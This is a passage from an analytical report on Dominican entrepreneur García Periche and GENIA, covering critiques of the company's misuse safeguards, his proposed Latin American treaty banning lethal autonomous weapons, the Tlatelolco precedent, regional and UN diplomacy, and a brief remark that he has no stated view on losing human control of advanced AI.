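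GENIA supported regulation but wanted to have a product first, according to Everett. García Periche said a working test version of its AI would be ready in December, but there is no sign that the company released one. There is a reasonable case for building first. Levy Daniel found that the EU's AI Act had shaped most of the region's AI bills, and countries with their own developers might write rules that suit them better. Everett objected that even a test version can do harm. Regulating the most dangerous uses early and the rest later could address both points.

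Everett also writes that García Periche expected AI to increase inequality and preferred "more inequality with less poverty" to more equality with more poverty. If the quotation is accurate, he put economic growth ahead of equality. GENIA Latinoamérica had taken a different position with NIST, calling for the gains from AI to be "shared equitably". Everett's mention of a "hoped-for 4th Superpower" suggests that García Periche also spoke of a united Latin America as a world power.

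Everett's main concern was misuse. He spoke to García Periche after the talk and came away unconvinced that GENIA had thought about how to keep its AI from strengthening drug cartels or authoritarian governments. He feared that such groups could buy a stake in GENIA because it is a for-profit company, or that Russia or China could win it over. He wanted written assurances before the United States gave its support, but with them he thought GENIA and LATAM 4.0 would be worth supporting.

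The essay is a weak source. Everett does not record his question or the answer, and he could not tell whether García Periche had misunderstood him, avoided the subject or been deliberately vague. He acknowledges that there may have been a language barrier and calls his own argument "highly speculative". His scenarios also assume that GENIA would have a powerful AI system, and there is no evidence for this. The essay is reasonable evidence of what García Periche talked about, but it does not show that he had no plan to prevent misuse. Everett's question was still fair, because a company that wants to supply AI to a whole region has to decide which governments and investors it will refuse, and GENIA has no known policy on this.

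### "IA por la Vida"

García Periche's most specific proposal is a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons in Latin America. In his University of Oxford profile, he says he is leading the initiative, which he calls "IA por la Vida" (AI for Life), based on the principle that "no machine should have the final decision about who lives or dies". He also hopes the region will pioneer AI that improves life. But he does not mention a draft treaty, a partner organisation or a government that has agreed to negotiate, so the initiative may have been little more than his own advocacy.

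The principle was already common among campaigners. Peter Asaro, a robotics ethicist with the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, said almost the same thing in an interview with La Marea (2024). He said the campaign began in 2012 to prevent the development of these weapons, and that there are now models that identify and attack targets without human involvement.

García Periche's principle would need more detail to work as a legal rule. It would allow a weapon whose operator approves each attack within seconds, with no time to check the target. Stop Killer Robots' *Los riesgos de las armas autónomas* (2020) calls for "meaningful human control", which is stricter, although governments would still have to agree on what counts as meaningful. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention.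 That definition could include missile defences, which García Periche's principle would not cover because their targets are not people.

Abinader gave the idea some support at the ENIA launch, when he spoke of "an international treaty to prohibit the use of AI as a weapon of war". Such a treaty would be broader than García Periche's proposal because it would not be limited to Latin America or to weapons that act without a person. EnSegundos.do does not report that he mentioned "IA por la Vida", so he may have been backing the general aim rather than the campaign. The strategy he launched that day was closer to García Periche's position because it called for a regional ban.

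A ban does not seem to have been a priority for Dominican diplomacy at the time. Three weeks earlier, Abinader had addressed the UN General Assembly. The text of his speech, *Discurso Presidente Luis Abinader para la 78 Asamblea General de la ONU* (Abinader, 2023), covers climate change, oil prices and above all the crisis in Haiti, but not AI or autonomous weapons.

### Could a regional ban work?

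The obvious precedent for García Periche's proposal is the Treaty of Tlatelolco, though he is not known to have cited it. Latin American governments opened the treaty for signature in 1967, five years after the Cuban missile crisis. Members may not test, make, acquire or host nuclear weapons, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined.

The main objection to a regional ban is that it would not bind the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons. India, Russia and the United States in particular have resisted negotiating a treaty since diplomatic talks began in 2014, according to Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*.

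Tlatelolco offers a partial answer. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states ratified the treaty's protocol for outside powers, promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members. A ban on autonomous weapons could have a similar protocol. Even without one, the ban could keep foreign forces from basing the weapons in member countries, and it would give the region a common position in UN talks.

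But autonomous weapons would be much harder to police. A nuclear weapon needs rare material and large facilities that inspectors can monitor. A software change could make a human-controlled drone autonomous, and it might look the same from the outside. Criminal groups are also a serious problem in a region with powerful drug cartels, and ICRC (2026) warns that autonomous weapons could spread to them and to non-state armed groups. A treaty would not bind a cartel directly, though it could require governments to restrict sales of the weapons and prosecute people who use them. A regional ban could help establish a norm, but it would offer little protection until the main military powers accepted limits too.

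### Regional and UN talks

Governments in the region have mostly pursued a worldwide treaty instead. In February 2023, Costa Rica hosted the first regional intergovernmental meeting on autonomous weapons, where the participating countries issued the Belén Communiqué. It called for the "urgent negotiation of a legally binding international instrument" with both prohibitions and regulations, The Tico Times reported.

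On 25 March 2023, the Dominican Republic hosted a meeting of leaders of the Ibero-American countries (Latin America, Spain, Portugal and Andorra) in Santo Domingo, where they issued SEGIB's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023). They said new technologies raised questions about the role of people in war, and called for a fuller understanding of how autonomy affects human control of weapons. The Dominican government was therefore involved in the issue more than six months before Abinader spoke of a treaty at the ENIA launch.

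The UN General Assembly passed non-binding resolutions on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and December 2024. The first led to the UN Secretary-General's *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2024), which summarizes countries' views on the weapons' risks and possible advantages. In October 2025, 21 countries submitted another draft, the UN General Assembly's *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2025). Six were Latin American: Brazil, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Mexico and Venezuela. The Dominican Republic was not an initial sponsor, but it raised autonomous weapons in its own UN statement that year.

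Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a ban on autonomous weapons by 2026, according to the United Nations' *Debemos prohibir las armas autónomas para 2026*. The ICRC was still arguing against the weapons in August 2026, and no treaty is known to have followed by early December.

Peru's AI law and Brazil's proposed one both ban autonomous weapons, according to the Brazilian researcher's essay. In Colombia, Representative Alejandro Toro presented a bill he had co-written to a working group on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Relatoría/Memorias de la decimotercera mesa de trabajo multiactor sobre regulación de IA*. National bans could make the regional treaty García Periche proposes easier to negotiate, but there is no sign that governments have begun talks on it.

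### Advanced AI and loss of human control

García Periche has no known public position on whether people could lose the ability to correct or stop advanced AI. His principle on weapons is about human authority over one kind of decision, and a government could follow it while handing many others to machines. His interest in "virtual minds" shows that he thinks about advanced AI, but he describes the subject as a question about knowledge rather than safety. The ENIA's passage on superintelligence cannot be firmly attributed to him.

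The Brazilian researcher found that the region's main AI laws and bills also have no provision on loss of control, but suggests a link between this risk and Latin America's long-standing concern about dependence on foreign powers. The link comes from the idea of "gradual disempowerment", in which AI slowly makes people less necessary to the economy, culture and government, so that they lose influence without any sudden takeover. García Periche's case for regional autonomy could easily include this risk, but he has not publicly made that argument.
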